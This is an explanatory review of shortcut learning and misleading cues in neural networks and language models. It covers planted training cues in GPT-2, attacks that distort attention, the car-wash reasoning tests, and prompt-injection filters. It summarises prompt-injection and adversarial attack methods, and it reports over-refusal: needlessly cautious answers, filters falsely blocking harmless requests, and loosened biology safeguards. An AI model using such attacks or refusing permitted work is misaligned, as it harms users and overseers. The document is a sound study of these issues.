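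Another of their tests bears more directly on whether attention causes errors. When they gave every position equal weight in the BiLSTM, its F1 score fell only from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB and by less than 0.01 on two news datasets. If a model does nearly as well with equal weights, its learned attention weights can't explain much of what it does.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that people who want to know which words mattered should use methods designed to measure that, such as gradients, instead of attention weights.

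### Switching off attention heads

Interventions can show whether a head affects the prediction. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 to classify about 25,000 excerpts from film reviews, planted a cue in the training data, and traced it through the network. One actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. The reviews containing these names made up about 0.3% of the data.

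Inserting the "bad" actor into positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and inserting the "good" actor into negative reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%. When the researchers raised the share of training reviews with a planted name to 1%, the model misclassified every review that contained the misleading name.

To find the components responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues ran the model on pairs of reviews that differed only in the actor's name, with the cue in one and a neutral name in the other. They copied the output of one component at a time from one run into the other and measured how much the scores for the two labels changed. A few attention heads in the last layers had by far the largest direct effect. The most important head also attended more to the cue than to neutral names.

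Feed-forward layers mattered too, especially the first. They added information to the vectors at the name's position, and the late heads carried it to the final token, where the model predicts the label. Copying only the path from the first feed-forward layer through these heads reproduced 57% of the accuracy loss on positive reviews.

Disabling the heads reduced the average drop in accuracy caused by a misleading name from 30 percentage points to 6. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. This selective effect is evidence that particular heads carry a shortcut, and it is the best of its kind for text.

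This evidence doesn't show that attention itself created the shortcut. The heads favoured those arbitrarily chosen names because of a few dozen training reviews. A network without attention could have learned the same association by another route, as Wang and Culotta's logistic regression did with "Spielberg". Eshuijs and colleagues also caution that other kinds of shortcut may work differently.

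In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) looked for a shortcut that nobody had deliberately introduced. CLIP matches images with descriptions. The versions they studied use a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. CLIP often mistakes a water bird for a land bird when the background is land. Yeo and colleagues identified the attention heads that contributed most to such errors and replaced those heads' outputs with an average over many images. They also strengthened features of the birds in other heads.

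In the smallest of three models, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 49.7% to 73.3%. But strengthening the bird features helped much more than neutralising the suspect heads, so most of this gain is not evidence about those heads. In another test, the researchers only neutralised suspect heads, then searched for photographs matching descriptions such as "evil person". A measure of gender imbalance in the results fell from 31.3 to 16.8 in the smallest model, but only from 13.3 to 12.0 in the largest.

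### A head that looks at the wrong place

A head can attend to an irrelevant feature without affecting the prediction. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found a head that favoured the corner of the image, where hospitals print text, over the lungs in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. In one X-ray, it gave 35% of its attention to a single corner patch, compared with the 0.5% each patch would get if attention were equal.

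Replacing the printed text with realistic tissue texture raised the head's attention to the lungs by about half in the affected images and hardly changed it in the others, so the text had been attracting the head's attention. Disabling the head in a classifier trained to diagnose chest X-rays changed the diagnosis in 4.9% of the affected images and 5.2% of the others. Disabling two more heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%.

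Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that removing three heads isn't enough because other parts of the network also carry the information about the text. This may be true, but the results are equally consistent with a classifier that makes little use of the text. The test with replaced text can't distinguish between these explanations because it measured attention, not diagnoses. The researchers also picked the two extra heads because their attention was narrowly focused, which is weak evidence that those heads responded to text.

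The head was already present in a model trained on ImageNet's ordinary photographs. It can't have learned there that a hospital's label predicts disease, and it may just respond to high contrast near the edge of an image. Further training on X-rays raised the share of affected images only from 61.5% to 62.5%. A classifier could later use the output of such a head, but the attention pattern alone doesn't show whether it has.

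### Finding cues by removing tokens

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, measured the influence of each image patch without using attention weights. They deleted one of the 196 patches at a time and recorded how much the probability of the correct class fell. Because a transformer can process the remaining patches alone, they did not need to fill the gap with a grey square, which might itself affect the prediction.

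Their main score divides the largest drop in probability from deleting a patch outside the object's bounding box by the largest drop from deleting a patch inside it. If those drops are 6 and 3 points, the score is 2. A score above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box.

Kang and colleagues compared three models with the same architecture on 26,317 ImageNet pictures that all three classified correctly. The average score was 0.64 for the model trained with labels, 0.68 for the one first trained to fill in missing patches, and only 0.35 for the one first trained to give consistent descriptions of different views of an image. Since all three used the same attention mechanism, training must account for the difference.

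High scores were common for images with watermarks and for very small objects. Images of ping-pong balls averaged between 3.2 and 4.8, depending on the model, partly because a ball may fill only one patch, so a model has to infer it from its surroundings. A paddle and a table are reasonable evidence of a ping-pong ball, so Kang and colleagues treat reliance on areas outside the box as only a rough measure of reliance on spurious cues. Deleting one patch at a time can also miss a watermark that covers several patches, because the remaining patches still provide the cue.

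### Changing the attention formula

Training several models with different attention formulas tests the mechanism more directly. *Your Attention Matters* (Tamayo-Rousseau, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared five versions in vision transformers, including standard softmax attention. Sigmoid attention scores each source token separately, so one token can gain weight without taking it from the others. Cosine attention compares only the directions of queries and keys, not their lengths. Linear attention replaces softmax with a calculation that needs less computation.

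The fifth version, doubly stochastic attention, limits the total attention any token can receive. In a table of attention weights with a row for each token being updated and a column for each source token, softmax makes every row sum to one but doesn't limit the column sums. If all four tokens in "a dull Spielberg film" gave "Spielberg" 83% of their attention, its column would sum to 3.3. Doubly stochastic attention makes the columns sum to one as well, so each token could give "Spielberg" only 25% on average. The layer does this by rescaling the rows, then the columns, and repeating until all the sums are close to one.

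The researchers used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They added artificial fog to the training images, the test images or both. The table shows what percentage of its clean accuracy each model kept, first with fog in both sets and then with fog only in the test images.

| Attention | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
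| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubly stochastic | 95.5 / 76.4 | 81.9 / 49.0 | 99.9 / 84.3 |
| Softmax | 92.0 / 75.6 | 80.0 / 51.5 | 94.8 / 81.8 |
| Cosine | 92.5 / 72.0 | 78.1 / 51.6 | 91.8 / 74.5 |
| Sigmoid | 87.6 / 71.3 | 70.0 / 41.7 | 92.6 / 72.1 |
| Linear | 1.1 / 76.3 | 1.8 / 39.1 | 96.1 / 76.3 |

Doubly stochastic attention degraded least whenever the training images contained fog, even when the test images were clean. Its lead over the next best version ranged from 0.1 to 3.8 points. With fog only in the test images, it ranked first on two datasets but third on CIFAR-100. Softmax was more accurate on CIFAR-100 in every condition because it started from 65% on clean images, compared with 59.2% for doubly stochastic attention. Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues attribute the collapse of linear attention on two datasets to unstable training.

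The attention formula can therefore affect how well a model tolerates noise, usually by a small amount if training succeeds. But the fog was unrelated to the labels and wasn't chosen to fool a particular model. Although the paper's full title mentions spurious correlations, none were planted in these experiments.

It is also unclear whether doubly stochastic attention would help against a planted cue. It limits the total attention each token receives, so the classification token could still give nearly all its attention to a director's name if the other tokens gave the name little. Researchers could test this by repeating the actor-name experiment with each attention formula.

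### Attacks aimed at attention

In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker disrupts attention in object detectors, which find and name the objects in a picture. In these detectors, a first network extracts features from the image, attention layers combine features from different locations, and a final stage predicts the objects.

The researchers changed each image too slightly for a person to notice, choosing the changes to distort the attention of the locations that contained objects. They calculated these changes without considering whether the detector's answers were right. They tried four distortions: spreading attention evenly, reversing its ranking of locations, shuffling it, and moving its peak to the least relevant location.

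On one widely used detector, all four attacks reduced accuracy from 42.1 out of 100 to below 3. Spreading attention evenly did the most damage, reducing accuracy to 0.97. Random changes of the same size left accuracy at 39.9, so the detector's failure depended on the direction of the changes and not just their size. A previous attack that targeted the detector's answers reduced accuracy to 4.1. The new attacks also worked on a detector in which each location attends to only a few others, reducing its accuracy from 56.8 to between 1.4 and 9.2.

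This is strong evidence that disrupting attention is enough to make a detector fail, but not quite proof, because changing the pixels also changes the features that attention combines. An attack designed for one detector reduced another's accuracy from 49.2 to 12.2, even though the two calculate attention differently. Both used the same type of convolutional network to extract features, so part of the damage may have come from changes to those features. Inserting the distorted attention weights directly while leaving the features unchanged would isolate the effect of attention.

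Even a perfect version of this test wouldn't show that a learned correlation caused the failure, because none of the four distortions is defined by a cue in the training data. Spreading attention evenly would also harm a detector that had learned only genuine features, since it still needs to combine information from the right locations. In language models, some adversarial text also has an unusually large share of attention influence just before the answer, but this doesn't explain why the model responds to the text as it does.

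### Networks without self-attention

Recurrent and convolutional networks are also prone to shortcuts and adversarial failures, so self-attention is not necessary for either, but it could still make them more common or more severe.

Comparisons between architectures often change several other things too. Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection*, tested five detectors of English and Swahili scam texts against misspellings, altered spacing and mixed languages. Under the worst attack, a decision-tree model lost 99% of its F1 score and a combined convolutional and recurrent network lost 72%. The two transformers lost at most 35%.

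The transformers had the advantage of pretraining on many languages, and they split words into pieces, so a misspelling leaves part of a word recognisable. The researchers also attacked the transformers differently, by targeting the words that received the most attention. The test set contained only about 71 scam messages. These results don't suggest that self-attention makes a detector more fragile, but they can't show that it protects one.

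Comparisons of image classifiers have been better controlled. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) describes a 2021 study in which Bai and colleagues compared a vision transformer with a convolutional network of similar capacity, trained in the same way. The two were about equally robust to adversarial attacks. Earlier studies had favoured transformers, but they used different training methods for the two designs. The transformer performed better on corrupted, unusual and restyled images, which Bai and colleagues attributed to self-attention after further tests. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites later work by Mo and colleagues, in which ordinary training gave transformers no consistent advantage under attack.

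More recent comparisons include Mamba, a design that reads tokens in order and stores information about them in a fixed-size memory. *RNN as Linear Transformer* (2025) tested image classifiers on several altered versions of ImageNet. Standard attention was the most accurate, followed by Mamba and then linear attention. In language models, *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports an average gradient sensitivity of 76 for Mamba and 18 for GPT-2. High sensitivity to small changes doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers, and the two models also differ in ways other than how they combine tokens.

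In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) compared two more closely matched models, Mamba and a transformer called Pythia, each with 2.8 billion parameters and trained on the same data. They asked true-or-false questions about research abstracts and found that certain inserted phrases made Mamba lose information from earlier in the text. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Mamba's score fell from 0.24 to an average of 0.09. Pythia's scores didn't fall on average, but its score without the phrases was only 0.03, which left little room for a drop.

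A stronger transformer of similar size stayed at 0.98 or above in the same test. Unlike Mamba, it had been instruction-tuned, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, transformers could plausibly do better here because attention can return to any earlier token within its context, while Mamba depends on what remains in its memory.

### What is specific to attention

Attention differs from other ways of combining tokens in that a late head can move information directly from a name anywhere in a review to the position that determines the label. With softmax, any weight the name gains also comes at the expense of other words. These properties can make a learned shortcut powerful, but they also let a model find the one word that matters in a long text.

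The evidence doesn't show that self-attention makes models more likely to learn shortcuts or more vulnerable to adversarial inputs in general. In the matched image comparison, self-attention made no difference under attack and helped on unfamiliar images. None of the comparisons above planted the same cue in the training data of a transformer and of an otherwise similar model without attention. The actor names would be a good cue for that experiment, since 0.3% of the reviews was enough to mislead GPT-2.

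## Everyday questions with misleading cues in current language models

GPT-2 learned to rely on the actors' names from a small dataset that the researchers controlled. Current language models learn from vast amounts of text, most of it undisclosed, and can discuss almost any subject. They can still get an everyday question wrong when it contains a detail that usually goes with a different answer.

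### The car-wash question

In February 2026, social media users began sharing chatbots' answers to a simple question. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there. All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models that month for Opper, a company that provides access to them. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first try, 42 chose walking, usually on the grounds that it was quick, saved fuel and was better for the environment. In ten more tries, five models were right every time and 33 were never right. Of 10,000 people given the same choice, 71.5% chose driving, so the answer is less obvious to people than jokes about the question suggest.

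A right answer didn't always mean that a model had understood the problem. Perplexity's Sonar model first recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In its next ten tries, it made the same argument but recommended walking.

The misleading cue is the short distance. Unlike Spielberg's name in a film review, it is usually a good reason for the answer it suggests, since most people would walk 50 metres on most errands. But the purpose of this trip is to wash the car, so the car has to go too. Models probably learned to connect short distances with walking from text in which that advice was right, but nobody has tested this by removing such text and retraining a model. The car-wash studies can therefore show that a cue sways a model's answer, but not that a correlation in the training data explains why.

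### How distance sways the answer

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured the effect of distance in seven open models. They made each model answer at once, without writing any reasoning, and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers:

s = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive)

A score of 0 means the model assigns the two equal probability, and a score of 2.3 means it assigns "walk" ten times the probability of "drive". The researchers increased the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for trips to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. A model that accounted for why the car was needed would favour driving to the car wash at every distance, so its score would stay below zero.

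| Model | Score at 10 m, car wash | Score at 10 m, coffee shop | First distance at which it prefers driving, car wash | First distance at which it prefers driving, coffee shop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | +12.8 | +26.7 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +5.0 | +13.8 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | +11.8 | +17.8 | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.4 | +6.1 | 1 km | 3 km |
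| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.7 | +4.6 | 3 km | never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | 10 m | 500 m |

In all seven models, the scores for the car wash and the coffee shop fell with distance in much the same way, with a correlation of 0.80 to 0.97 between the two curves. The car-wash curve was lower by an average of 2.0 to 10.1, depending on the model, so the purpose of the trip had some effect. But a short enough distance could outweigh it.

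The hypothetical NLI model described earlier combined "nobody" with the rest of a sentence pair in the same way. Each piece of evidence multiplied the odds of an answer, which is equivalent to adding a fixed amount to a score like s. Adding works for independent clues, but bringing the car is a requirement that holds however short the distance is.

GPT-OSS-120B chose driving for all six wordings of the question at 100 metres, yet its score also fell with distance. It was right because it had little tendency to choose walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. Its success also depended on how the researchers asked. In Wunderlich's test, where it had to give a reason, it recommended driving only once in ten tries.

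A model forced to answer immediately may give different advice from what a user would get. GPT-OSS-20B preferred walking to the coffee shop even when it was 100 kilometres away, which it might not have recommended after some reasoning. But Li and colleagues found a similar effect when 14 models answered in their own words. Average accuracy on 19 everyday problems was 70% when the misleading cue was strong, such as a car wash 50 metres from the front door, 76% when the cue was of medium strength, and 84% when it was weak.

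Models can give the right answer even when they weigh a requirement against a cue. In another test, researchers varied the price of a cheaper shop that could not provide the service the user needed. The curves with and without this obstacle again had similar shapes. Five of six models still chose the right shop at every price, because the obstacle had a large enough effect on the score.

### Questions in which the catch is missing

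A model that always recommended driving would pass the car-wash test. To detect this, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden constraint. For example, one edit changes the object someone has to move from a couch, which is too heavy to carry, to a lamp. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the answer to each version and the edit reversed that answer. In July 2026, they asked ten models to choose between two options, seven times for each version.

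They scored each model by its selectivity, which compares how often it chooses the cautious answer, such as driving, in the two versions:

selectivity = P(cautious answer | constraint applies) − P(cautious answer | constraint removed)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that always recommends driving scores 0. GPT-5.4 gave the cautious answer 92% of the time when it was needed and 31% of the time when it was not, so its selectivity was 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. The table's last column shows how often each model gave the cautious answer when it was needed in the 16 pairs most like the car-wash question, where some object has to be at the destination.

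| Model, July 2026 | Cautious when constraint applies | Cautious when constraint is removed | Selectivity | Cautious when an object must be present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.96 |
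| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | – |

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher than the human raters, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The human score is also inflated, because the same raters' judgements determined which pairs stayed in the test.

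Every model gave needlessly cautious answers more often than it missed a real constraint. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed one, so it would have ranked first in a test without the edited versions, but it ranked fourth in selectivity. Some models may have learned that such questions usually contain a catch, which would itself be a shortcut. The car-wash question was famous by July 2026, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on discussions of it may have done better when the constraint applied.

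By then, the best models rarely failed on questions like the original, but others still did. When someone asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to their car, the ten models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

Spelling out the missing fact helped the models that tended to overlook it. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy was 16 points higher with a hint, such as that the couch was too heavy to carry, than with an irrelevant clause of the same length, such as one about the couch's colour. The irrelevant clause changed the ten models' accuracy by at most about two points.

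### Prompts that seem to solve the problem

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tried to solve the car-wash problem with better instructions. Asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work through the situation, task, action and result raised its accuracy from 0% to 85%. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same instructions worked every time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 when used alone. They worked in 0% and 30% of 20 attempts inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in their products.

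In the 30% case, only two of the six correct answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. Another five answers mentioned this but didn't recommend driving, so a model may state the relevant fact without acting on it.

Neither study included a question to which "walk" was the right answer, so their results could reflect either better reasoning or a general push toward driving. Li and colleagues used their pairs to test three other instructions: to think step by step, to list the conditions for success, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction produced a statistically reliable gain in selectivity, of just 0.04. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most prominent object or place was unavailable, reduced DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53. The model became much more cautious when no constraint applied.

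Automated grading can introduce the same bias. When Li and colleagues gave a grading model a description of the original constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the edited questions as wrong. Without that description, it graded all of them correctly.

### Plans that cannot work

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) introduces a harder test called SaliTrap, which consists of 1,145 requests for help with a plan that can't work. In one, the user asks how many trips a worker will need to move 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, 8 kilograms at a time, and what the trips will cost at 8 yuan each. The arithmetic gives 38 trips and 304 yuan, but the sand would run out of the funnel. In another, the user plans to pay at a supermarket with amusement park tokens.

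To pass, a model must explain why the plan won't work and not go on to produce the plan anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. Eight of the twelve models scored below 30%, and MiniMax-M2.7 came last with 8.8%.

As with Adversarial NLI, these scores don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept only requests that had already made a model fail, and they favored those that caused more serious failures. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns answering draft requests. If a model noticed the problem, an automated editor rewrote the request to hide it better.

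Models did worse on requests that contained more numbers, across all four kinds of trap in the test. Wu and colleagues argue that numbers lead a model to calculate instead of considering whether the plan is possible. That is plausible, but the comparison uses different requests, and those with more numbers may have been harder for other reasons. Adding numbers to the same request would test the explanation better.

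The researchers also tested whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge or had failed to use it. For cases in which a model had noticed the problem but helped with the plan anyway, they removed the story and asked only about the impossible part, such as whether an open funnel can hold sand. The four models in this experiment answered 90% to 97% of these questions correctly.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the request suppressed knowledge the models had. The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the models had already shown some of that knowledge by identifying the problem. The researchers did not repeat the experiment with cases in which a model had not identified the problem, so missing knowledge could still explain some of those failures.

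### Why DeepSeek V4 Pro leads one test and fails the other

DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity on CORE-100 but passed only 14.4% of SaliTrap. Three other models also took both tests, and their ranking on SaliTrap was almost the reverse of their ranking on CORE-100.

| Model | CORE-100 selectivity | CORE-100, cautious when constraint is removed | SaliTrap, passed | SaliTrap, noticed the problem but helped anyway |
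| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.876 | 0.12 | 14.4% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.843 | 0.12 | 23.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.816 | 0.18 | 44.5% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.610 | 0.31 | 41.2% | 21.1% |

One reason is that the tasks differ. CORE-100 presents the right action as one of two options, so the model only has to recognise it. In SaliTrap, the model is asked for a plan or a calculation but is never asked whether the idea is workable, so it has to raise the objection itself and then decline the task.

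The scores also depend on how responses that identified the problem but helped anyway are counted. If they counted as passes, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score would rise to 47.6%, and GLM-5.1's would rise from 27.1% to 71.1%, the highest of any model. Whether these responses are failures depends on what they say. A user who has been clearly warned that the funnel will not hold sand may not be harmed by also learning how many trips the plan would involve.

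SaliTrap has no requests in which the plan would work, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. This may favour models that are often cautious without reason. GPT-5.4's caution lowered its selectivity on CORE-100 but could have raised its score here, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's restraint could have lowered its score. The results in the table are consistent with this explanation, but four models are too few to establish it.

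Wu and colleagues tested instructions as a remedy for misleading cues. When they told models to check first whether the task was physically possible, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score rose from 13.4% to 42.5%, and GLM-5.1's rose from 25.9% to 57.4%. This remedy is hard to judge because the same instruction might also lead models to reject sensible plans.

The selection of requests explains why scores were low overall, but not why DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than the other models in the table. V4 Pro was not one of the four models used to select the requests, although DeepSeek R1 was.

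### Irrelevant text in mathematics problems

Earlier research on distraction mostly used school mathematics. In 2023, Shi and colleagues created GSM-IC, which adds an irrelevant sentence to each problem. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced GSM-NoOp, which adds details that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. The best-known results from both tests come from models that developers have since replaced. By July 2025, leading reasoning models were highly accurate on GSM-IC even when they reasoned at length, according to *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025).

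More recent tests use harder problems and longer distractions. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added text to problems from AIME 2025, a competition for strong high-school students. The added text was an unrelated document, an unrelated chat, or a misleading passage that a language model had written to resemble the problem. The table shows scores out of 100, published in January 2026.

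| Model | No added text | Unrelated document | Unrelated chat | Similar but misleading passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 82.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 59.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |

The first two models lost between 3 and 8 points, or about one to two and a half of the 30 problems in AIME 2025. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, lost more than 20 points whatever the added text was. A misleading cue probably doesn't explain most of that loss, because a random document has no particular connection to a wrong answer. It is a more likely explanation for DeepSeek R1's loss, which was 35 points with the similar passage but only 6 or 7 with the unrelated texts.

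Lee and colleagues also found that models attended disproportionately to the added text, especially when they answered wrongly. As with the attention weights in film reviews, this doesn't show that attention caused the errors, because a model that had already started to use the misleading text would also attend to it.

Further training reduced the problem. A version of Qwen3-4B averaged 24.6 across 11 tasks when misleading passages were present. Reinforcement learning on distracting examples raised the average to 31.5, and adding a reward for identifying the useful information raised it to 33.4. Part of the gain may have come from extra practice at the tasks themselves.

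### Does more reasoning help?

The strongest evidence that reasoning protects models comes from OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025). The paper tested two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on arithmetic problems. An attacker controlled one marked part of the prompt, which the models were told to ignore. In one attack, the attacker filled that part with many solved examples whose answers were all one too high, hoping the model would continue the pattern.

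Longer attacks worked better, but for an attack of any given length, the success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. There were some exceptions when the model did little reasoning. For example, when the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven, a little more reasoning at first made the attack more successful, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to produce that answer. More reasoning also stopped the model from following most instructions hidden in web pages.

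More reasoning was less effective as a defense when the attacker could insert any vectors, including ones that match no real token. With enough of these vectors, attacks still succeeded at the highest level of reasoning tested. More reasoning also gave little protection against harmful requests that an attacker had reworded, where it was often unclear whether an answer broke the rules.

In the arithmetic attacks, the misleading pattern was in the prompt, not in the training data. The prompt also specified which text to ignore, and the model could use its reasoning steps to follow that instruction. Someone who asks about a car wash, however, does not say that the distance is irrelevant.

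Gema and colleagues tested models without such a warning. In a typical question, they told the model that the user had an apple and an orange, inserted up to five irrelevant statistics or pieces of code, and asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% when the researchers asked for long reasoning about the statistics. It tended to try to use every detail in the prompt. OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

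With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% between its shorter and longer attempts at each question. The researchers let the model choose how long to reason, so an attempt may have been long because the model was already confused. This makes the comparison weaker evidence that longer reasoning caused the decline. When the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves, the decline disappeared.

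A variation on this task gives better evidence of a learned shortcut. The researchers wrote trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles. In one, a room of people had a 50.7% chance that two shared a birthday, as in the birthday paradox, and the models had to give the number of rooms. They often identified the paradox and attempted its complicated solution. When the researchers requested a set amount of reasoning, adding irrelevant sentences made the models more accurate, whereas distraction alone should have made them less accurate. The added text apparently made the puzzle harder to recognise.

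Reasoning can also lead a model to rely on plausible but less useful features. Gema and colleagues asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to the actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing it examples of other students and their grades largely prevented this.

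On questions like the car-wash one, reasoning appears to have a small effect. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) tested models in March 2026 on 100 short questions with misleading cues. Extended reasoning raised overall accuracy by about 3 points for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the five questions that required an object to be present, it raised GPT-5.4's score by 13.3 points and lowered Claude's by 6.7. But the published totals imply only 15 answers per model in each category, so GPT-5.4 got two more answers right and Claude got one fewer.

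### Does a larger model do better?

Larger models do not reliably do better than smaller ones of the same generation. In Li and colleagues' distance test, Qwen3-14B preferred walking to the car wash more strongly than Qwen3-8B did. In Wunderlich's test, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right in all ten tries, while the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in four. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o Mini both scored 39.7% on BrainBench.

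Newer models have improved much more clearly. GPT-5.4 scored 70.7% on BrainBench. Li and colleagues tested 14 models on a wider set of everyday problems. On the questions about an absent object, Qwen3.5-27B got 78.3% right, compared with 54.4% for the older but slightly larger Qwen3-32B. Changes in training are a likely reason, but developers usually change the data, training method and model design together, so these comparisons can't show which change made the difference.

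## Trigger words in safety filters and wording effects in medical advice

A cue that leads a chatbot to recommend walking to a car wash does little harm. Cues matter more in software that blocks unsafe requests or advises patients, because an irrelevant word may keep someone from getting a useful answer or seeing a doctor.

False refusals are a practical problem for companies. In August 2026, Anthropic relaxed the biology safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the change cut blocks by about 85%, although the safeguards still covered work such as virology and toxicology. This figure comes from a system in use, but we can't tell from it whether particular words caused the blocks. Researchers have looked for causes by testing released models and filters in the laboratory.

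### Harmless requests with suspicious words

Many of these tests concern defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read, such as a web page. Developers can fine-tune the model on labelled examples of attacks and harmless prompts. They can also add a filter, a separate classifier that checks each prompt before the model receives it. Attacks often contain words such as "ignore" and "override", which also occur in harmless requests.

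Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested five filters on 113 harmless requests, each containing three words common in attacks. They then removed those words and tested the requests again. The table gives the share of requests each filter blocked, along with its result on about 4,000 ordinary harmless requests.

| Filter | Ordinary requests | Requests with trigger words | Same requests without them |
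| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The paper's best-known figure, a rise of up to 50 points from a single trigger word, comes from comparing LakeraGuard's first two results. But those results come from different requests, and each request in the second group contained three trigger words. Removing the words is a better test because the rest of each request stays the same. LakeraGuard still blocked 47.7% of the requests after the words were removed, so most of its false alarms had some other cause. Trigger words explain much more of ProtectAIv2's behaviour, since its block rate fell by 30 points without them. They also explain most of PromptGuard2's few false alarms. But deleting words can leave an odd sentence that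 itself looks suspicious, so this test may understate their effect.

Li and colleagues also asked two models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, whether requests were attacks. They tested each model without defence training and with two training methods, StruQ and SecAlign. On the requests with trigger words, Llama's false alarms rose from 8 (7.1%) without a defence to 18 (15.9%) with SecAlign, while Mistral's fell from 2.7% to zero. Li and colleagues put the effect of a trigger word at 40 to 50 points for fine-tuned models as well as filters, but their results for the fine-tuned models don't support that.

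### Position and topic

The fine-tuned models reacted far more strongly to position. Li and colleagues put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and counted how often a model gave no readable answer to each. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, Mistral without a defence failed to answer 2.7% of the first questions and 2.3% of the second. After SecAlign training, it failed to answer 1.1% of the first and 89.6% of the second. With StruQ, the figures were 2.4% and 62.2%.

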